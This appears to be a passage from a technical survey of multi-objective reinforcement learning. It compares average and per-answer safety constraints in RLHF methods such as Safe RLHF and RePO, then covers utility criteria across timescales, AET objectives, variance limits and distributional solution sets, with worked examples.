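In Safe RLHF, λ falls when the average cost is within the limit, but in RePO it never falls. Peng and colleagues avoid the usual method because strong duality normally requires a policy whose average is strictly below the limit. RePO limits the average of max(C, 0) to zero, and no policy can have an average below that.

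For a fixed λ, Safe RLHF maximises the average of R − λC, where R is helpfulness, apart from a term that keeps the model close to its original version. This average is linear in R and C, so SER and ESR are equivalent. RePO maximises the average of R − λ max(C, 0), which is ESR with a nonlinear utility.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, another method that limits the average cost. They started from two small language models. The cost model and GPT-4 each judged what share of the answers were safe:

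| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
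| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

Safe RLHF met the average limit by a wide margin on Llama, yet the cost model used to train it rated 23% of its answers unsafe. RePO produced the highest share of safe answers in every comparison without making the models less helpful. But GPT-4 judged 28% to 31% of RePO's answers unsafe, so it was still far from meeting the constraint on every prompt. GPT-4's judgments are more independent evidence than the cost model's ratings, because the researchers used the same cost model for training and testing. On Alpaca, they also compared RePO with models that other teams had trained and released, so some of the difference there may come from the training setup.

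### Replies and alternatives

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) defends limits on the average. It argues that enforcing safety for each answer makes training brittle because it requires searching all possible answers for the worst violation. That objection applies to a strict worst-case constraint, but RePO averages over sampled answers and doesn't search for the worst one. The two methods differ only in whether they average before or after replacing negative values with zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* penalises max(E[C], 0), whereas RePO penalises E[max(C, 0)]. For the two prompts with costs of −10 and 5, these penalties are 0 and 2.5.

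A stronger argument for limiting averages is that operators often care about rates. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) describes an operator who wants a model to assist with at most a few percent of harmful requests and to refuse at most a few percent of legitimate ones. If each answer scores 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, the average is the harm rate, and safe answers can't offset harmful ones. But the limit works only if the scorer's average matches the true rate. In one experiment, the scorer overstated the refusal rate by 0.16. Training therefore pushed hard against refusals, although only 2% of answers were excessive refusals, and the harm rate on new prompts fell only from 8.9% to 7.6%.

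An overall failure rate can also hide failures concentrated in one kind of request. A model that fails on 2% of all prompts could fail on every prompt about self-harm, if those make up 2% of the total. An operator who uses rates should therefore set separate limits for the most serious kinds of request.

Several later methods tighten the constraint in other ways:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) gives a probabilistic guarantee that the average limit holds. This protects against an unlucky training sample, but not against safety compensation.
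- *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) aims for a model that, at every level of harm, is no more likely to exceed that level than a reference model. The result is only as safe as the reference model requires.
- *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) applies the remaining-budget method of Sootla and colleagues while the model is writing an answer, so the developer doesn't have to retrain it.
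- *Every Sample Counts* (2026) puts a constraint on each training example. Its model refused 99.8% of unsafe prompts, and 96.6% of its answers were harmless. In a general test of helpfulness, judges preferred its answers to those of the original model 45.0% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss.

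## Applications where utility arises on several timescales

A delivery robot's electricity bill averages out over many trips, but its battery has to last through each one, and a hard collision causes damage in a single time step. SER, ESR and RSR each apply the utility function on one of these timescales, so a designer who picks only one leaves out some of what the owner cares about.

### Utility at a single time step

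Returns of scalarised rewards (RSR) is the criterion that applies the utility function to the reward at each time step and then adds up the results. If R_t is the reward vector at step t and an episode has T steps,

RSR = E[u(R₁) + u(R₂) + … + u(R_T)]

Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car that hits something. The risk of injury rises faster than the force of the impact, so many gentle bumps do less harm than one violent crash with the same total force. Suppose harm is the square of the force. RSR squares each force before adding, so ten bumps with a force of 1 do 10 units of harm and one crash with a force of 10 does 100. ESR adds the forces before squaring, so both trips would count as 100.

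RSR is appropriate when the utility of one step doesn't depend on what happens in the others. It is the easiest of the three criteria to optimise because each step yields a single number and these numbers add up, so ordinary reinforcement learning works and the policy doesn't have to remember past rewards. RSR also works with *successor features*, a technique that learns the expected total of each of several features and can then quickly find a good policy for any weighted sum of them. The designer adds u(R_t) as another feature with a weight of 1. SER and ESR don't generally fit this technique, because they apply the nonlinear function after summing the rewards.

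Under RSR, a time step has to be as long as the period over which harm builds up. Suppose a worker can tolerate 25 units of a toxic substance a day. If a step lasts half a day, two half-day shifts with 15 units each look safe, but the worker has absorbed 30 units by the evening.

### A rota for toxic work

Mertens and colleagues chose toxic exposure as their main example because its effects arise on several timescales. A high dose within 24 hours can do immediate harm, and toxicologists also distinguish effects that build up over weeks, months and years. In the simplified example, a company assigns three workers to three tasks each day, one worker per task, and an episode is a 30-day month. Each worker's dose is a separate objective, counted as a negative reward.

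A worker's daily dose is the toxicity of the task times one minus the worker's skill, plus some random noise, and it can't fall below zero. Without the noise, the daily doses are:

| | Task 1 (toxicity 70) | Task 2 (toxicity 25) | Task 3 (toxicity 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 (skill 0.75) | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Worker 2 (skill 0.6) | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Worker 3 (skill 0.2) | 56 | 20 | 8 |

The utility functions are S-shaped. For each worker, the daily function is close to 1 for small doses, 0.5 at a dose of 25 and close to 0 well above that. The monthly function has the same shape, with its midpoint at 400. Both functions add up the three workers' scores, so the maximum is 3. Mertens and colleagues apply the daily function to each day's doses for RSR. They apply the monthly function to each month's totals for ESR and to the average monthly totals for SER.

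The three workers narrowly fail to all meet the monthly target of 400. The tasks have a combined toxicity of 105 a day, or 3,150 a month. Worker 1 absorbs a quarter of the toxicity they work with, so they reach a dose of 400 after handling 1,600 units. Worker 2 reaches it after 1,000 units and worker 3 after 500. Together they can handle 3,100 units, 50 too few. If the company shares the exposure so that everybody gets the same dose, each gets about 406. The noise raises this slightly, because doses can't go below zero and so a lucky day doesn't fully offset an unlucky one.

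The daily limit conflicts with the monthly one. Only worker 1 can do task 1 without exceeding 25 units in a day, but doing it every day gives them a monthly dose of 525. To stay below the monthly limit of 400, worker 1 can do task 1 on at most 21 days, even if they do task 3 on the other nine. On those nine days, somebody else does task 1 and gets a dose of 28 or 56.

### The policies that Mertens and colleagues found

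They used a different algorithm to train a policy for each criterion. For RSR, they used a deep version of Q-learning on the daily utilities. For ESR, they used EUPG, the method that Roijers and colleagues tested on fish and wood. For SER, they used a policy-gradient method that applies the utility function to estimated average returns. They also tried a combined objective, the product of the average daily utility, the ESR and the SER. No existing method could maximise this product, so they used an evolution strategy, which tries many random changes to a policy's parameters and moves towards those that score well.

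- Under RSR, the workers mostly stayed on the tasks that match their skills.
- Under ESR, the workers switched tasks, and all three ended the month at around 400. Some of them exceeded the daily limit on some days.
- Under SER, workers 1 and 2 rotated to stay below 400, while worker 3 took the excess.
- Under the combined objective, the workers also switched, but worker 3 did the most toxic task even more often than under SER.

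Mertens and colleagues conclude that the company needs more staff or better protection, and that an employer who looked only at ESR or RSR might not notice this. They had expected SER to spread long-run exposure as evenly as possible over all the workers, but the SER result was different.

### Whether the criteria explain the results

The utility functions are simple enough to check this by hand. The table below gives the scores of three rotas without the noise. In the last rota, worker 3 always does task 1, worker 1 does task 2 and worker 2 does task 3.

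| Rota | Monthly doses (workers 1, 2, 3) | Monthly utility (SER and ESR) | Average daily utility | Combined objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks matched to skill | 525, 300, 240 | 1.92 | 2.98 | 10.9 |
| Equal doses | 406 each | 1.40 | about 2.7 | about 5.3 |
| Worker 3 always on task 1 | 188, 120, 1,680 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 7.9 |

Without noise, a fixed rota produces the same doses every month, so its SER and ESR are equal. Randomising doesn't help under SER, because a fixed rota can reach practically any average that a random one can. The best score is therefore the same under both criteria, and sacrificing worker 3 scores much higher than equal doses under both. EUPG found roughly equal doses, which suggests that its policy scores well below the best one. The algorithms, rather than the criteria, probably explain why the ESR policy is balanced and the SER policy sacrifices a worker.

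The sacrifice results from the shape of the utility function, which soon flattens out above 400. A worker who has already had 600 units therefore loses almost nothing more, on this scale, by going to 1,680. Spreading the exposure works when the average dose lies on the flat, safe part of the curve. If every task were half as toxic, equal doses would come to about 203 each and score 2.94, while sacrificing worker 3 could never score more than 2. The sacrifice also depends on adding up the workers' scores. If the company maximised the lowest of the three scores instead, equal doses would be best, scoring 0.47 against 0.08 for the skill-matched rota and practically 0 for the sacrifice.

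The combined policy has a similar problem. The skill-matched rota scores 10.9 on the combined objective, while the full sacrifice scores 7.9. Adding noise narrows the gap, but the rota still scores higher. The evolution strategy therefore seems to have missed a better policy, close to the one Mertens and colleagues had already found under RSR. They also describe the workers as safe under RSR, although worker 1 ends each month with about 525 units.

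The study ran only three seeds per experiment and describes its results as an illustrative proof of concept. Because it used a different algorithm for each criterion, more seeds would not separate the effect of the criterion from that of the algorithm. Scoring every policy under all four objectives would have shown that some policies were not the best for the objective they were trained on. The main point doesn't depend on the experiments, since the table of doses already shows that the daily and monthly limits conflict.

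The timescale of effects that build up over about 90 days was left out for simplicity. These effects span three monthly episodes, so they correspond to the N-episode criterion with N = 3.

### When one criterion can absorb another

Mertens and colleagues suspect that such problems are common, and give two more examples. In radiotherapy, doctors spread radiation over many sessions to limit damage to nearby organs, but the total dose has to be high enough to kill the tumour. RSR suits the damage, which arises session by session, and ESR suits the effect on the tumour, which depends on the whole treatment.

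A designer can handle this case with ESR alone by recording the damage in each session as an extra objective. Suppose the damage is the square of the session's dose. Thirty sessions with 2 units each give a total dose of 60 and a total damage of 120, while a single session with 60 units gives the same total dose and a damage of 3,600. The utility function for the whole treatment can then weigh total dose against total damage. This works whenever the total harm is the sum of the harm at each step, because the rewards already include the nonlinear relation between dose and damage.

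Their other example is a company that fills customers' orders. It wants a short average completion time, because that lowers its costs, but a few very long waits can lead to bad reviews that damage its reputation. Mertens and colleagues suggest combining SER and ESR. If the cost is proportional to the average time, ESR is enough, because the company can define a utility for each order that falls in proportion to its completion time and includes a penalty for a very long wait. The company needs both criteria only if the average itself has a nonlinear effect, for instance if a contract pays a bonus when the average is below ten minutes.

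### An objective with a function on each side of the average

Kim and colleagues proposed a general form for such cases in the AETDICE paper. They call it Aggregation–Expectation–Transformation (AET) and write it G(E[F(R)]), where R is the return of an episode. Since G already stands for the vector return here, the outer function is called A below:

AET = A(E[F(G)])

F turns each episode's return into one or more utilities. E averages each utility over episodes, and A combines the averages into one score. If F leaves the return unchanged and A is the utility function u, the result is SER. If F is u and A leaves the average unchanged, the result is ESR. If F and A are both linear, the result is a weighted sum.

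AET adds to ESR only when F returns several utilities. If F returns just one, an increasing A ranks policies the same way as ESR. For the company with the bonus, F could return the completion time and a penalty for a long wait, and A could apply the bonus to the average time and subtract the average penalty.

The combined objective for the toxic rota also has this form once the designer adds the daily utilities to the rewards. F then returns the total daily utility, the monthly utility and the three monthly doses, and A multiplies the three resulting scores. But the algorithm AETDICE doesn't cover this case, because it needs a concave A and the S-shaped curves make this one non-concave.

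AETDICE learns from a fixed dataset of past episodes. It adds the time step and the rewards collected so far to the state, and uses the increase in F at each step as the reward. An ordinary single-objective method can maximise ESR in the same way. Because a nonlinear A depends on all episodes together, AETDICE then works out how often the best policy would visit each state and take each action there, with a penalty for differing too much from the dataset. Finally, it trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those the best policy would take more often. The dataset therefore has to cover many combinations of states and collected rewards, which becomes harder with every additional objective.

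### The two-step example

The example by Kim and colleagues with the returns (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) and logarithmic utility is small enough to solve by hand. If the policy chooses the three actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the SER is

log(9p₁ + 4p₂ + p₃) + log(p₁ + 4p₂ + 9p₃)

The two averages add up to 10 if the policy never takes the middle action, and to less if it does. For a given sum, the sum of their logarithms is highest when the averages are equal. The best policy under SER therefore chooses each outer action with probability 1/2, which gives an SER of log 25. Under ESR, the middle action is best, with a utility of log 16 compared with log 9 for either outer action, but earlier rewards can change this. If the system has already collected (2, 0), the third action is best, with log 27 compared with log 24 for the middle one.

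Kim and colleagues also define a family of objectives between ESR and SER, called the balanced scalarised return (BSR). A number α between 0 and 1 sets how much of the curvature lies inside the average and how much outside:

- The inner function is (x^α − 1)/α for each objective.
- The outer function is the sum of (y^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α) over the resulting averages.

When an exponent reaches zero, the logarithm replaces the formula. At α = 0, the logarithms are inside the averages, which gives ESR. At α = 1, they are outside, which gives SER apart from a shift of 1 in each average. In the example, the coin toss beats the middle action when the average of 9^α and 1 exceeds 4^α, which happens for every α above 1/2. At α = 1/2 the two options tie, because the average of 3 and 1 is 2, the square root of 4.

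### Taxi, maze and walking robots

In Fair-Taxi, a taxi serves two groups of passengers in distant parts of a grid. It can carry one passenger at a time and has 50 steps per episode. The policy trained for ESR served both groups in each episode, while the policy trained for SER served only one, which varied at random between episodes.

The policies differ within an episode. For example, when the taxi has served the first group three times after 25 steps, the ESR policy switches to the second group, while the SER policy continues with the first. A policy trained with α = 0.45 does one or the other at random.

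In the point maze, an agent earns more reward the closer it is to each of several goals, which lie in different corridors. The table shows each policy's score under the two criteria, averaged over three seeds, in a maze with three goals.

| Trained for | Taxi: ESR | Taxi: SER | Maze: ESR | Maze: SER | Maze: average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESR | 1.20 | 1.13 | 6.79 | 10.15 | 86 |
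| BSR with α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.75 | 4.72 | 11.14 | 120 |
| SER | 0.11 | 1.80 | −0.19 | 12.81 | 214 |

Each policy did best under the criterion it was trained for, unlike in the toxic-exposure experiment. In the maze, the SER policy collected about two and a half times as much total reward as the ESR policy, because it didn't spend time travelling between goals. A user who needs some of each reward in every episode would have to accept the lower total.

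The taxi's ESR scores are hard to interpret. A true logarithm would give minus infinity to any episode that leaves one group without a ride, so the finite score of 0.11 must come from a softened one. The size of the loss therefore depends on how Kim and colleagues softened the logarithm.

In the taxi problem, the policy with α = 0.5 kept nearly the full SER score but lost almost the whole ESR advantage, so it wasn't halfway between the others. Training for the compromise also had no clear benefit under BSR, since it scored 12.04 in the three-goal maze and a simpler method that Kim and colleagues trained for ESR scored 12.03. A designer who uses this family should train policies for several values of α and show the user the outcomes of each, because one can't tell from α alone how balanced a typical episode will be.

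AET can also express preferences that neither SER nor ESR can. Kim and colleagues trained a four-legged robot that could move in two directions. The utility for each direction was convex, so the robot got more utility by concentrating on one direction within an episode. When A was the sum of the two average utilities, the robot always moved in the same direction. When A was the sum of their logarithms, it moved in one direction in 67% of episodes and in the other in 33%.

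They also trained a two-legged robot to cover as much ground as possible for its energy use. The robot often collapsed when the objective put a strong emphasis on energy. They fixed this by adding a logarithmic utility for staying upright, with a threshold at 80% of the maximum. They describe this as a penalty on episodes that come close to the threshold, but their formula applies the logarithm to the average over episodes. This objective would allow some episodes below the threshold if others make up for them, so a designer who needs a per-episode safety limit would have to move the logarithm inside the average.

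To use AET, a designer has to specify every utility in F, including its curvature, as with ESR. They also have to decide how the average utilities trade off against one another. Like SER, AET with a nonlinear A generally violates the independence axiom.

### Limiting the variation between episodes

Some users mainly care about the average but can't cope with large swings. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2021), in *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning*, describe a fishing company that trades time at sea against the size of the catch. It needs a good average to maintain its cash flow, but if catches vary widely, it runs out of storage after a large one and disappoints its customers after a small one. Vamplew et al. propose maximising SER subject to a limit on the variation between episodes.

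Their example is the benchmark in which a submarine searches for treasure. One policy returns with a treasure of 1 after one time step and another with a treasure of 124 after 19. Alternating between them yields, on average, a treasure of 62.5 in 10 steps. Alternating between a treasure of 3 after 5 steps and one of 50 after 14 yields, on average, 26.5 in 9.5 steps, but each treasure is 23.5 away from the average, compared with 61.5 for the first pair. A user who dislikes variation might choose the second pair.

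Vamplew and colleagues give an algorithm only for the special case where the system may not randomise. In their test problem, the system first receives either 1 or 3 units of the first objective, with equal probability, and then chooses one of five actions. The user wants at least 4.4 units of the first objective and as much as possible of the second.

| Approach | Average outcome | First objective reaches 4.4 |
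|---|---|---|
| ESR: choose after seeing the first reward | (4.6, 5) | In every episode |
| SER with randomisation | (4.4, 7.5) | On average |
| SER without randomisation: always the same action | (4.5, 6) | On average |

Always taking the same action yields 6 units of the second objective in every episode. But the first objective is 3.5 or 5.5, depending on the first reward, so half the episodes still miss the threshold. Ruling out randomisation removes only the variation that the policy causes. Outcomes can still vary, as when the same drug works differently for different patients.

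The designer has to specify which objectives should vary less, how to measure the variation, and how much of it is acceptable. Variance is a risky measure because it also counts unusually good results. Suppose one policy always gives (1, 1) and another gives (2, 2) or (4, 4) with equal chance. The second is better in every episode, but a strict limit on variance would exclude it. The fishing company has a reason to dislike large catches because it can't store them, but for most users, a limit on how often or how far results fall below an acceptable level fits better.

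### Keeping every policy that could be best

A designer who doesn't know the utility function can postpone the choice. The Pareto front of average returns keeps every policy that could be best under SER, but it can leave out the best policy under ESR. Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, propose a larger set that compares whole distributions. One policy dominates another in their sense if two conditions hold:

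1. For every outcome vector v, the chance of ending up at or below v on all objectives is no higher than with the other policy.
2. On at least one objective taken alone, the policy has a strictly better distribution, meaning that it is never more likely to end up at or below a given level and is sometimes less likely.

The *distributional undominated set* contains every policy that no other policy dominates. It always includes the Pareto front and can include other policies. For example, a patient might choose between a treatment that gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chance and one that always gives (0.45, 0.45). The second treatment is off the Pareto front because its average is lower on both objectives, but it stays in the distributional undominated set because it never gives the patient 0 on either objective.

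Mertens and colleagues describe the set as containing, in theory, all optimal policies under both criteria. But the proof for ESR covers only two objectives, and only users for whom an extra unit of one objective is worth no more when they already have a lot of the other. The sum of logarithms meets this condition, but the product, which Röpke and colleagues use in their example, doesn't.

Suppose one policy gives (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal chance, and another gives (1.1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chance. The second has the better average outcome, (0.55, 0.5) against (0.5, 0.5), so a solution set based on average outcomes leaves out the first. But if utility is the product of the two objectives, the first policy's average utility per episode (ESR) is 0.5 and the second's is 0. A patient who benefits only from relief and tolerability together could lose their best treatment this way. The designer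 therefore doesn't need the exact utility function in advance, but does need to know whether the objectives substitute for each other or are only useful together.

The set can also become very large. Röpke and colleagues generated random problems of three sizes and ran each size with five seeds:

| States, actions, time steps | Average number of policies in the set | Share also on the Pareto front | Average computing time |
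|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 3 | 13 | 40% | 1.4 minutes |
| 10, 3, 5 | 372 | 6% | 1.8 hours |
| 15, 4, 7 | 639 | 3% | 17 hours |

These numbers would have been higher if the algorithm hadn't merged similar distributions whenever a set exceeded a fixed limit during learning. Röpke and colleagues also define a smaller set, which leaves out any policy that a mixture of the others dominates. On the largest problems, this set still contained 53% of the policies, about 340. That is too many distributions to compare by eye, so the designer also needs a way to narrow them down, such as asking the user to rank a few at a time while showing the spread of results for each.
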